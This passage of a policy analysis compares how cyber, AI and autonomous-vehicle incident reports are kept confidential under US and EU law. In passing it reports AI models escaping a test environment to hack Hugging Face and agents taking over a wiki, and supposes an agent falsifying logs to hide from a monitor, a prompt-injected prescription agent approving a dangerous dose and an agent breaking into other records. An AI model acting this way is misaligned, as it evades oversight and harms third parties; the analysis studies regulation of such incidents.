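More text doesn't necessarily help. The SEC's 2023 rule also added a section on managing cyber risk to annual reports, which raised the median number of cybersecurity statements in Adams and Moore's sample from 24 to 44. A Finnish study of 3,440 companies' reports from the rule's first year found that investors were largely indifferent, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*.

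Some researchers have proposed using Form 8-K for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate filings, gives reasons for caution. It cites earlier work showing that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in their filings. It also cites evidence that cyber risk warnings became less predictive of later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to publish them regardless of their exposure.

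### The SEC's cases over the SolarWinds attack

A company that writes its own account of an attack can make it sound smaller than it was. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that had found the SolarWinds hackers in their systems. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings that they had played down the breaches in their public disclosures.

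| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had occurred, and the hackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The hackers had reached a limited number of emails | They had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Only generic warnings about intrusions | Hackers had entered its network | $995,000 |
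| Mimecast | Hackers had taken some code and credentials | What kind of code they had taken, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

These statements predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on general rules against misleading investors. Calling an attack hypothetical after it has happened is misleading, and Avaya's statement left out the files, though it was accurate about the emails. The SEC's case against Mimecast is weaker because the company had disclosed the attack, and the dispute was over how much detail investors needed.

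Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC was judging the companies in hindsight and penalising them for leaving out immaterial details. They also pointed out that Item 1.05 was meant to focus on an incident's impact, not its technical details. If companies respond by disclosing every detail to be safe, their filings could become harder to read without becoming more useful.

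The SEC has since dropped its best-known case of this kind, which it brought against SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, when the two dissenters were in the majority. The SEC said this decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, and the unit it created in February 2025 listed fraudulent cybersecurity disclosure among its priorities. The four settlements stand, but companies would probably conclude from this that the risk of a penalty for a vague statement has fallen.

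The 2022 Act could make such statements harder to check. Suppose the hospital group tells CISA that hackers copied 40,000 patient files but tells investors that the hackers reached "a limited number of records". The SEC could not bring a case using information it obtained solely from the report to CISA. It could demand the group's internal records, but it would first need some other reason to suspect a problem.

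### The European rules

The European Union has separate rules for organisations that suffer attacks and for companies whose products have security flaws. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers operators of important services, such as hospitals and power companies. They must send a national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

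NIS2 keeps incident reports largely within government, and national contact points send anonymised totals to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months. But an authority can inform the public about a particular incident, or make the operator do so, if this would help deal with the incident or otherwise serve the public interest. It must consult the operator first. Under NIS2, reporting does not by itself increase an operator's liability, but there is no equivalent of the US ban on using the report for enforcement.

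Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the authorities can inform users themselves. Authorities can delay sharing the details with one another if doing so would create a security risk.

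This division seems better than a single rule for everyone. A patient can do little with a description of the hospital's network, but the owner of a vulnerable router needs to know about the flaw, even if the manufacturer would prefer not to disclose it.

### Does confidentiality increase reporting?

The case for confidentiality is that a company under attack fears lawsuits, regulators, bad publicity and further attacks, so it will report sooner and more fully if the law removes some of those fears. This argument is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for car crashes, which other drivers and the police can see. A cyberattack may leave no trace outside the victim's network, in which case the government cannot tell that a report is missing.

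No study appears to have directly tested whether confidentiality leads to more, faster or more candid cyber incident reports. The 2022 Act cannot provide evidence until companies start filing under it.

The best available evidence on whether confidentiality encourages companies to report comes from voluntary sharing. Since 2002, companies that volunteer information about the security of critical infrastructure have been able to claim an exemption from FOIA. The exemption covers even the company's identity, according to the Government Publishing Office's text of the law. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats added protection from lawsuits and limited how regulators could use the information. Congress still decided in 2022 that it had to make reporting compulsory. Confidentiality evidently did not get companies to share enough, although they might have shared even less without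 it.

The lapse of the 2015 law may offer a better test. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that autumn in the deal that reopened the government (Byte Back, 2026). If companies shared much less during the gap, that would support the case for legal protection. But the gap was short, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026, according to CyberEyeQ Newsletter.

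Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years. Their request is good evidence that companies value the law's protections, but weaker evidence that the protections increase sharing, because a company benefits from immunity even if it would have shared the information anyway. According to Byte Back, critics consider the law ineffective at reducing cyber risk.

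Companies publish Item 8.01 filings voluntarily and under their own names, so publicity doesn't deter every victim from reporting. But some of these companies may have expected customers or journalists to find out anyway, and companies that kept quiet don't appear in the data. Supporters of confidentiality can also cite aviation, where people who report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment.

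The 2022 Act keeps reports secret from the public and also limits how regulators and courts can use them, so if reporting rises, even good data will not show which protection caused the increase. If companies mainly fear that someone will use their reports against them in court, Congress could perhaps make more of each report public while still barring it as evidence. But a plaintiff's lawyer would learn from the published account which internal records to demand.

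### When an AI developer is a victim and when it is a maker

Much of the case for secrecy depends on the company being the victim of a crime. An attacker can use a published report to strike again, and the victim often bears much of the harm itself. Adams and Moore make this point about ransomware and contrast it with data breaches, where more of the harm falls on other people. When a manufacturer sells a faulty product, such as a car with weak brakes, its customers suffer most of the harm. Publishing a report helps people avoid the product, and there is no attacker to exploit it.

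Hackers broke into SolarWinds' systems, and the company's own software update then carried their code to its customers. SolarWinds had a good reason to keep the details of its network secret, but its customers urgently needed to know which versions of the software were dangerous.

An AI developer can be in any of these positions. If hackers break into Corvane's servers and copy the code of its prescription agent, Corvane is a victim, and a confidential report with a warning to similar companies may be enough. But if the agent confuses pounds with kilograms, Corvane is the maker of a faulty product. There is no attacker to hide information from, and clinics need to know which version made the mistake and how the mistake affected patients.

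Suppose someone hides an instruction in a message to a clinic, and the agent follows it and approves a dangerous dose. Corvane was attacked, but the attack worked because its product followed an instruction it should have ignored. Corvane has much less reason to withhold the fact that hidden instructions can change a prescription than to withhold their exact wording, because clinics that knew of the problem could immediately start checking the agent's decisions.

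The cyber model fits even less well if Corvane's agent breaks into another clinic's records while trying to complete a task. The clinic is then the victim, and an exemption designed for victims would protect the company responsible for the intrusion. This is a reason to be careful with laws such as California's, which similarly exempts AI incident reports from public records requests.

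## What do the AI incident laws say about trade secrets?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to an authority. None of these laws requires the authority to publish the reports, and the two states exempt the reports from public records requests. A developer therefore rarely has to argue that part of an incident report is a trade secret. The question comes up more often with the safety documents that developers must publish on their own websites, and each developer decides for itself what to redact from them.

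### What California requires developers to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of these models to report any "critical safety incident". An event qualifies if it fits one of these descriptions:

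- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

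A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

These thresholds exclude most of the failures an ordinary user might suffer. Even if Corvane had built its prescription agent on a frontier model, confusing pounds with kilograms would not be a loss of control in the usual sense, and the error affected eleven patients, far fewer than fifty.

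The law also did not cover a much more prominent case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider this a reportable incident under SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

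A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident". A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but does not have to. NHTSA, by contrast, requires carmakers to update their crash narratives.

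Suppose a developer finds that an AI agent used by its own engineers has been falsifying its activity logs to hide from a monitoring program. The developer could describe this in three sentences without explaining how the monitor works. A report this short is unlikely to contain a trade secret, so withholding all of it from the public would need another justification.

### Who can read a California report

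SB 53 makes incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services "exempt from the California Public Records Act". The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and the summaries that large developers send every three months about the risks from their internal use of their models. No official has to decide whether a particular sentence is confidential, because the legislature exempted every report in advance.

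California's constitution requires the legislature to give a reason for limiting public access in this way. The reason in Section 6 of SB 53 is that publishing these documents might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Section 6 does not mention trade secrets or competition.

This reason is good for some reports, at least for a while. Publishing how the agent fooled the monitor could help someone get another agent past it. But once the developer has fixed the monitor, publishing that an agent falsified its logs is much less dangerous. The exemption has no end date and doesn't distinguish the fact of the deception from the method, so it protects both permanently.

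The exemption also may not cover every 24-hour alert. It applies to reports that a developer submits to the Office of Emergency Services, but the alert can go to the police or another agency instead. A requester could argue that an alert sent there is an ordinary public record, although the agency might be able to withhold it under other rules, such as those for investigations.

The office or the state's Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they "shall strongly consider any risks related to trade secrets", along with risks to public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. They do not have to consult the developer or explain their decision. Once a federal agency holds a copy, California's exemption probably does not protect it from a FOIA request, so the agency would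 need a federal ground to withhold it, such as Exemption 4. The developer could then have to defend its trade secrets much as Tesla did.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

Aggregation works well when there are many similar events, as with attacks on hospitals, but only a few companies build frontier models and the reporting threshold is very high. If the office reviews only one incident in a year, it has nothing to combine it with. Readers might guess the company if the office describes the falsified logs in useful detail, but they would learn almost nothing if it only reports one case of "deceptive techniques". The first annual report will show how the office handles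 this.

### Redactions in published safety documents

SB 53 has a different rule for documents that developers must publish. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments.

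A developer may redact these documents when "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the original for five years.

If the developer in the example removed the score at which its monitor alerts staff, it might state in the public version of its framework that it had withheld an alert threshold because an attacker could use the number to avoid detection. Readers would know what kind of information was missing and could judge whether the reason was plausible. NHTSA's standard redaction notice and FDA's code for commercial information in device reports give readers less information.

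The list of permitted reasons is also narrower than the US category of confidential business information (CBI), because it excludes information that is merely commercial and private unless another law protects it. However, SB 53 does not define "trade secret", and a developer would probably rely on the definition used in trade secret theft suits, which is broader than the one under FOIA.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, a developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the description can be vague if a full one would reveal the secret. Second, no official approves the redactions. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a compliant document, but would first need some reason to suspect that the hidden text was not sensitive. Because of the five-year rule, the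 text should at least still exist if the Attorney General asks for it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition could apply if a redaction left the rest of a document misleading.

As a result, the public can learn more about a developer's plan for handling incidents than about an incident in which the plan failed. A developer must give a reason for redacting its plan, but no reason is needed for its incident report to stay secret.

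### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, giving it the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a similar definition of an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

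New York's main change is the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and has the same four parts as California's. A report written this quickly is more likely to be incomplete or wrong, and the developer does not have to amend it.

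New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, even after the office passes them to another government body. But the office has more freedom to share reports than California's does, because it "may consider, at its discretion, any risks related to trade secrets", while California's officials must consider them "strongly". If a New York official thinks the state's health department needs to know how a model evaded its monitor, the Act lets the official share that information even if it is a trade secret.

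New York's annual report starts a year later, in January 2028. It must also contain anonymised and aggregated information and leave out trade secrets. But the office must include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", which might let it explain a type of failure that the incident totals would hide.

The office's power to make regulations could matter more. Wiley quotes a provision that allows "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. The office might use this power to require a public account once the developer has dealt with the danger, but it would still have to work around the exemption for the original report. It has not yet had a chance to use the power.

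New York copied California's rule on redacting published documents almost word for word, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows. New York's penalties are higher for repeat violations, at up to $3 million.

### How much to redact

Developers often use other companies' data, software or test materials under confidentiality agreements. Martinez, writing in the American University Business Law Review, argues that under SB 53, a developer may breach such an agreement if it redacts too little from a published document, and may face a penalty if it redacts more than is necessary under the law. The statute does not specify how much redaction is enough.

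The wording makes it harder to redact a supplier's secrets, because it protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and does not mention anyone else's. The developer would have to argue that the redaction was necessary to comply with another law, such as trade secret law. Martinez thinks it is unclear which justifications would suffice.

Martinez also points out that the redaction rule applies only to published documents, so a developer presumably cannot redact what it sends to the state. Secrecy agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, which should cover the initial incident report. They may not allow voluntary disclosures, which could include amended incident reports because SB 53 permits but does not require them. A developer that discovered a supplier's software had caused an incident might therefore hesitate to correct its first account.

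Martinez proposes that companies rewrite their agreements to expressly allow disclosures that SB 53 requires or permits, perhaps with notice to the supplier first. This would solve much of the problem, though a supplier with enough bargaining power could refuse. The risk of a penalty also seems modest for now, since the Attorney General would have to detect an excessive redaction and then prove that it was unnecessary.

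Other critics worry that developers will redact too much. Before SB 53 became law, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers might avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets in their published safety protocols. The law firm ZwillGen advises companies to avoid excessive redactions that could make their disclosures less effective. These concerns are compatible with Martinez's, because the law uses the word "necessary" but doesn't assign anyone to decide what it means before publication. Evasive developers can therefore redact without approval, and cautious ones have no way to get a ruling first. NHTSA's procedure is slow, but it ends with a decision by the chief counsel.

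### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, so three states now have frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the Attorney General, and the law's definition of an incident resembles California's, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

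President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. KPMG warns that the order or the White House's national policy framework for AI could lead to challenges to the state laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that displaces the three state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that a possible federal bill is taking its core elements from state laws and bills, so a federal law might resemble them.

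If Congress replaced the state laws, federal incident reports would fall under FOIA unless Congress exempted them, as it did for cyber incident reports in 2022. Without such an exemption, the agency would have to show foreseeable harm before withholding a report under Exemption 4, so the public could gain some access to reports that California and New York now keep secret.

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state's office can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. New York requires these developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so its office might never see some incidents, which would then be missing from its annual summary.

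### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report any "serious incident". Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

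The threshold is much lower than California's, since harm to one person can be enough. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident happened. Under *Article 73*, the provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting several countries. A provider can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

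On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for comment (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, lists transparency and public trust among the purposes of reporting. It covers definitions, deadlines and overlaps with other laws, but contains no instructions on claiming confidentiality or publishing reports.

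The template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers much more than California's form, with fields for the software version, the number of users affected, a comprehensive description of what went wrong and the provider's findings on root causes. Carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the narrative confidential, but the EU template has no box for this request. An authority that wanted to release part of a report would have to work out which parts were secret, or ask the provider.

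Under the draft guidance, Article 73 leaves many incidents to older laws. It does not cover cars. For AI medical devices, it covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so a wrong diagnosis is reported under the medical device rules and will eventually be recorded in a database to which the public has limited access. If Corvane's agent counted as a medical device, the overdoses it caused would be reported the same way. The secrecy of an AI incident in Europe therefore often depends on which product contains the AI.

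The Commission expected its final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but it does not appear to have published a final version. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month.

The effect on Article 73 is not entirely clear. The article is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, separate from the main requirements for high-risk systems, and an online edition of the Act still gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and an authority would struggle to enforce it if the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. In practice, providers will probably not have to file these reports before December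 2027.

### Who decides on secrecy in the EU

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets", including source code, in the information they receive. A provider doesn't have to mark passages as confidential or substantiate a trade secret claim. Because the duty protects the secrets of any person or company, it would also cover a provider's secrets in a report filed by one of its customers.

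Article 78 protects only particular information in a report, whereas California's exemption covers the whole report. If a recruitment system rejected applicants with foreign surnames, for example, an authority could publish that fact and keep the system's source code secret. Confidentiality does not limit the authorities' power to issue warnings, so they could tell other employers to stop using the system. The article also keeps the trade secrets directive's exception for whistleblowers.

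But the Act gives officials little reason to use this freedom. They may breach Article 78 if they publish too much, and Article 73 doesn't require them to publish anything. They must also apply the confidentiality duty "in accordance with Union or national law", so two countries could reach different decisions about the same incident.

The European Union also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary information and to delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects companies if hackers break into an authority's systems, but researchers studying incidents over a long period may find that authorities have deleted old reports, even if the trade secrets in them have lost their value.

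### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and those with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025. The 2026 postponement concerned high-risk systems.

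The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, and Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter covers incident reports. The Commission published a matching template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that developers who sign the code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under the code, developers should also consider near misses, which the Act does not mention, when they reassess risks. The falsified logs might count as a near miss if they caused no harm, so the developer could have to consider them internally without sending anyone a report.

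Article 78 applies to the Commission, so it covers these reports too. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, but did not disclose when the report arrived or which provision it was filed under. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition of a serious incident. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Neither the date nor the provision seems likely to be a trade secret.

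OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The reports the Commission already had evidently did not give it a complete picture.

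### The laws compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Probably from December 2027 in practice | Since August 2025 |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
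| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for certain incidents | Without undue delay |
| Faster alert to police or another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | None | None |
| Public records requests for the report | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on EU and national law | Depends on EU and national law |
| Who decides what is confidential | The legislature, for all reports in advance | The legislature, for all reports in advance | The authority | The Commission or national authority |
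| Regular public information the law requires | Anonymised annual summary from 2027, sent to the governor and legislature | Anonymised annual summary from 2028, sent to the governor and legislative leaders | None | None |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make whole incident reports confidential, as the 2022 cyber reporting law does. For safety frameworks and transparency reports, they rely on public statements written by the company, and usefully also require it to explain its redactions.

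The AI Act is harder to place among the four designs. Articles 55 and 73 are closest to confidentiality by statute, because the duty of secrecy applies automatically and the public normally sees nothing. But authorities may release any information that is not confidential, so the EU could publish much more without changing Article 78.

None of these laws lets developers replace individual incident reports with periodic summaries, so they avoid the main problem with FDA's old programme, at least for incidents above their thresholds. None of them has developers make trade secret claims field by field. Before the first crash report arrived, NHTSA had decided that most of its form would be public. Neither the two states nor the EU has made a similar decision, even for the date of an AI incident.

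## What can no longer be learned once a report is redacted?

A redacted crash report omits which software the car was running, whether the system was designed for that road, and how the crash happened, though it still shows the city, the month, the model of car and what it hit. In May 2026, Tesla released the previously redacted narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes. For half of the collisions with fixed objects, the narratives gave a different explanation from the one the public fields suggested.

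### What each hidden field would answer

| Hidden field | Question that outsiders can't answer | Partial substitute in the public fields |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Did a software update make crashes more or less common? | The car's movement, which sometimes indicates which product was on |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Did someone use the system where it wasn't meant to work, or did it fail where it should have worked? | Road type and speed |
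| Narrative | What caused the crash? | Object struck, speed and movement before the crash |

A carmaker can change how its cars drive with a software update. To find out whether an update helped, a researcher would compare the crashes of cars with and without it. If the software version is redacted, the month of the crash is a poor substitute, because cars don't all update at once.

Tesla's redactions also hide whether Basic Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane on highways, while Full Self-Driving also handles city streets. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* infers that Full Self-Driving was on in Batavia, Illinois, because the car was turning left at a junction, which Autopilot can't do. In a crash on an interstate near Pattonsburg, Missouri, either product could have been steering. According to Electrek's *Tesla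 Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Tesla had redacted the system, hardware and software versions, which the form listed separately at the time.

The ODD field matters most when a system may have been used on a road it wasn't designed for. In July 2025, a Tesla drove through a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed the driver of another car. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* explains that Autopilot does not respond to stop signs. If Autopilot was on, the driver had probably used it on a road it wasn't designed for, which would be closer to misuse, although a regulator could still ask why the car allowed it there. If Full Self-Driving was on, it may have failed at a task it was built for, which would be closer to malfunction.

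Without the narrative, even a detailed record can fit several causes. In May 2026, a Tesla ran off a street in Clute, Texas, and its driver died. Tesla's report gives a speed of 104 mph and confirms that driver assistance was engaged. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* considers three explanations: the system may have contributed, the speed may be wrong, or the driver may have had a medical emergency, as police first believed, and pressed the accelerator while the system was on. The narrative could at least say whether someone had pressed the accelerator, though it might not establish the cause, since a company may write it before it knows what the cause was.

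NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) explains that the redaction notice records only a company's claim, so the notice is not evidence that the missing text is sensitive.

### The 17 robotaxi crashes

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. Until May 2026, it was the only company to redact every narrative in its ADS crash reports. Noah Washington, a journalist at Torque News, examined 18 of the redacted reports. They showed that five crashes involved fixed objects, four involved SUVs, and one each involved a cyclist, an animal and a bus. Without the narratives, he could not tell whether the cyclist had darted into traffic or the system had failed to detect the cyclist.

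Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* gives a condensed version of each narrative that Tesla then released. The table below sorts them by whose movement led to the contact, using this rule:

- If a remote operator was driving, the crash belongs to the operator.
- If another vehicle or rider moved into the Tesla, the Tesla was struck, even if it was moving.
- If the system was driving and the car touched a fixed or parked object, the contact belongs to the system.
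- Crashes with animals, and contacts that followed earlier damage to the car, are unclear.

| Category | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Struck by another vehicle or rider | 8 | Five hit the rear of the Tesla, a reversing car hit its side, a pedicab clipped its mirror, and a turning bus sideswiped it |
| Contact by the system | 5 | The car touched a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck |
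| Remote operator driving | 2 | The operators hit a metal fence and a construction barricade |
| Unclear | 2 | A dog ran into the car as it steered away, and a punctured tyre touched a kerb |

The pedicab and the bus both hit a Tesla that had stopped at a red light, which answers Washington's question about the cyclist.

Other counting rules would give slightly different totals. Treating the dog like any other road user would give nine Teslas struck by others, and ignoring the puncture would give six contacts by the system. The categories also do not establish who was at fault. In one crash, the Tesla stopped at a yield sign and crept forward, and an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later sought medical care. The SUV's driver may have been at fault, but hesitant driving by the system could have contributed.

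A more serious limitation is that Tesla wrote the narratives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested how much a company's wording affects this kind of coding. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. A language model that read only the narratives reached the same result in only seven. Tesla also released its text in updated versions of the reports, so the public cannot check whether the wording matches what NHTSA first received.

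### What the public fields had already shown

Electrek's list also gives the speed and the object or vehicle involved in each crash. Sorting the crashes by those details before reading the narratives shows what the narratives added.

| What the public fields indicated | Crashes | What the narratives added |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla was at 0 mph | 6 | Another vehicle or rider hit it in all six |
| The Tesla was moving and hit a fixed object | 6 | The system was responsible for three, remote operators for two, and one followed a puncture |
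| The Tesla was moving and touched another vehicle or a trailer | 4 | Others hit the Tesla in two, and the system hit something parked in two |
| The Tesla was moving and touched an animal | 1 | Still unclear |

Without the narratives, a careful reader could have guessed the cause of the six crashes at 0 mph, but would probably have blamed the driving system for all six collisions with fixed objects and been wrong about three. Remote operators caused two of those three, which calls for a different remedy, such as better training or a lower speed limit for remote driving.

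Tesla could have disclosed the remote driving without releasing a narrative, because the form has a public field for the type of operator. In May 2026, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a hidden tree stump in Houston. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that this was the first time Tesla had entered "Remote" in that field.

Narratives can also show that a failure has happened before. In September 2025, a robotaxi hit a metal chain while turning into a parking lot in Austin, and eight months later another did the same in Dallas. A field that records only that a car hit a fixed object would not show that both cars had failed to avoid the same kind of thin obstacle.

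A narrative can also make a crash look less alarming. The Machine Record, an online registry of AI incidents, lists a September 2026 robotaxi crash in Dallas as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury involving hospital care. According to the narrative, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a customer later alleged that they had sought medical care.

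Readers can use the public fields to check the narrative. In its report on a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but entered "Backing" as the car's movement before the crash. Perhaps the car had stopped and then tried to back away. A reader needs both entries to notice the apparent discrepancy.

### How far hidden reports could change the answer

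Suppose a reader wants to know what share of crashes happened because the system drove into a fixed or parked object. If a share *r* of all reports is hidden, and a share *p* of the visible reports show this fault, then the visible reports with the fault make up *p*(1 − *r*) of all reports.

If none of the hidden reports shows the fault, that is also the true share. If all of them show it, the true share is higher by *r*. It must therefore lie in this range:

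*p*(1 − *r*) ≤ true share ≤ *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*

These limits are called worst-case bounds because they require no assumption about what the hidden reports contain. The gap between them always equals *r*, so hiding 40% of the reports puts them 40 percentage points apart.

| What the public can read | *r* | *p* | Possible share of contacts by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 17 narratives | 100% | None to count | 0% to 100% |
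| Only the eight in which others hit the Tesla (hypothetical) | 53% | 0% | 0% to 53% |
| All 17, with the two unclear ones treated as hidden | 12% | 33% | 29% to 41% |

The last row applies the formula to narratives that are public but inconclusive. Five of the 15 clear narratives show a contact by the system, so *p* is 33%. Two more narratives are unclear, so *r* is 12%. Counting the remote operators' crashes as well would raise the range to 41–53%.

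Public fields can narrow the bounds on the share of crashes the system caused, even when every narrative is hidden. If we assume that a Tesla listed at 0 mph did not drive into anything, the system can have caused at most 11 of the 17 crashes. That narrows the range from 0–100% to 0–65%.

A company chooses what to redact and knows what the reports contain, so the hidden reports may not resemble the visible ones. Using *p* as the estimate for the hidden reports would be reasonable if they had been chosen at random. In the hypothetical row, a reader who treated the eight visible narratives as a random sample would conclude that the system never drove into anything, although it did so at least five times.

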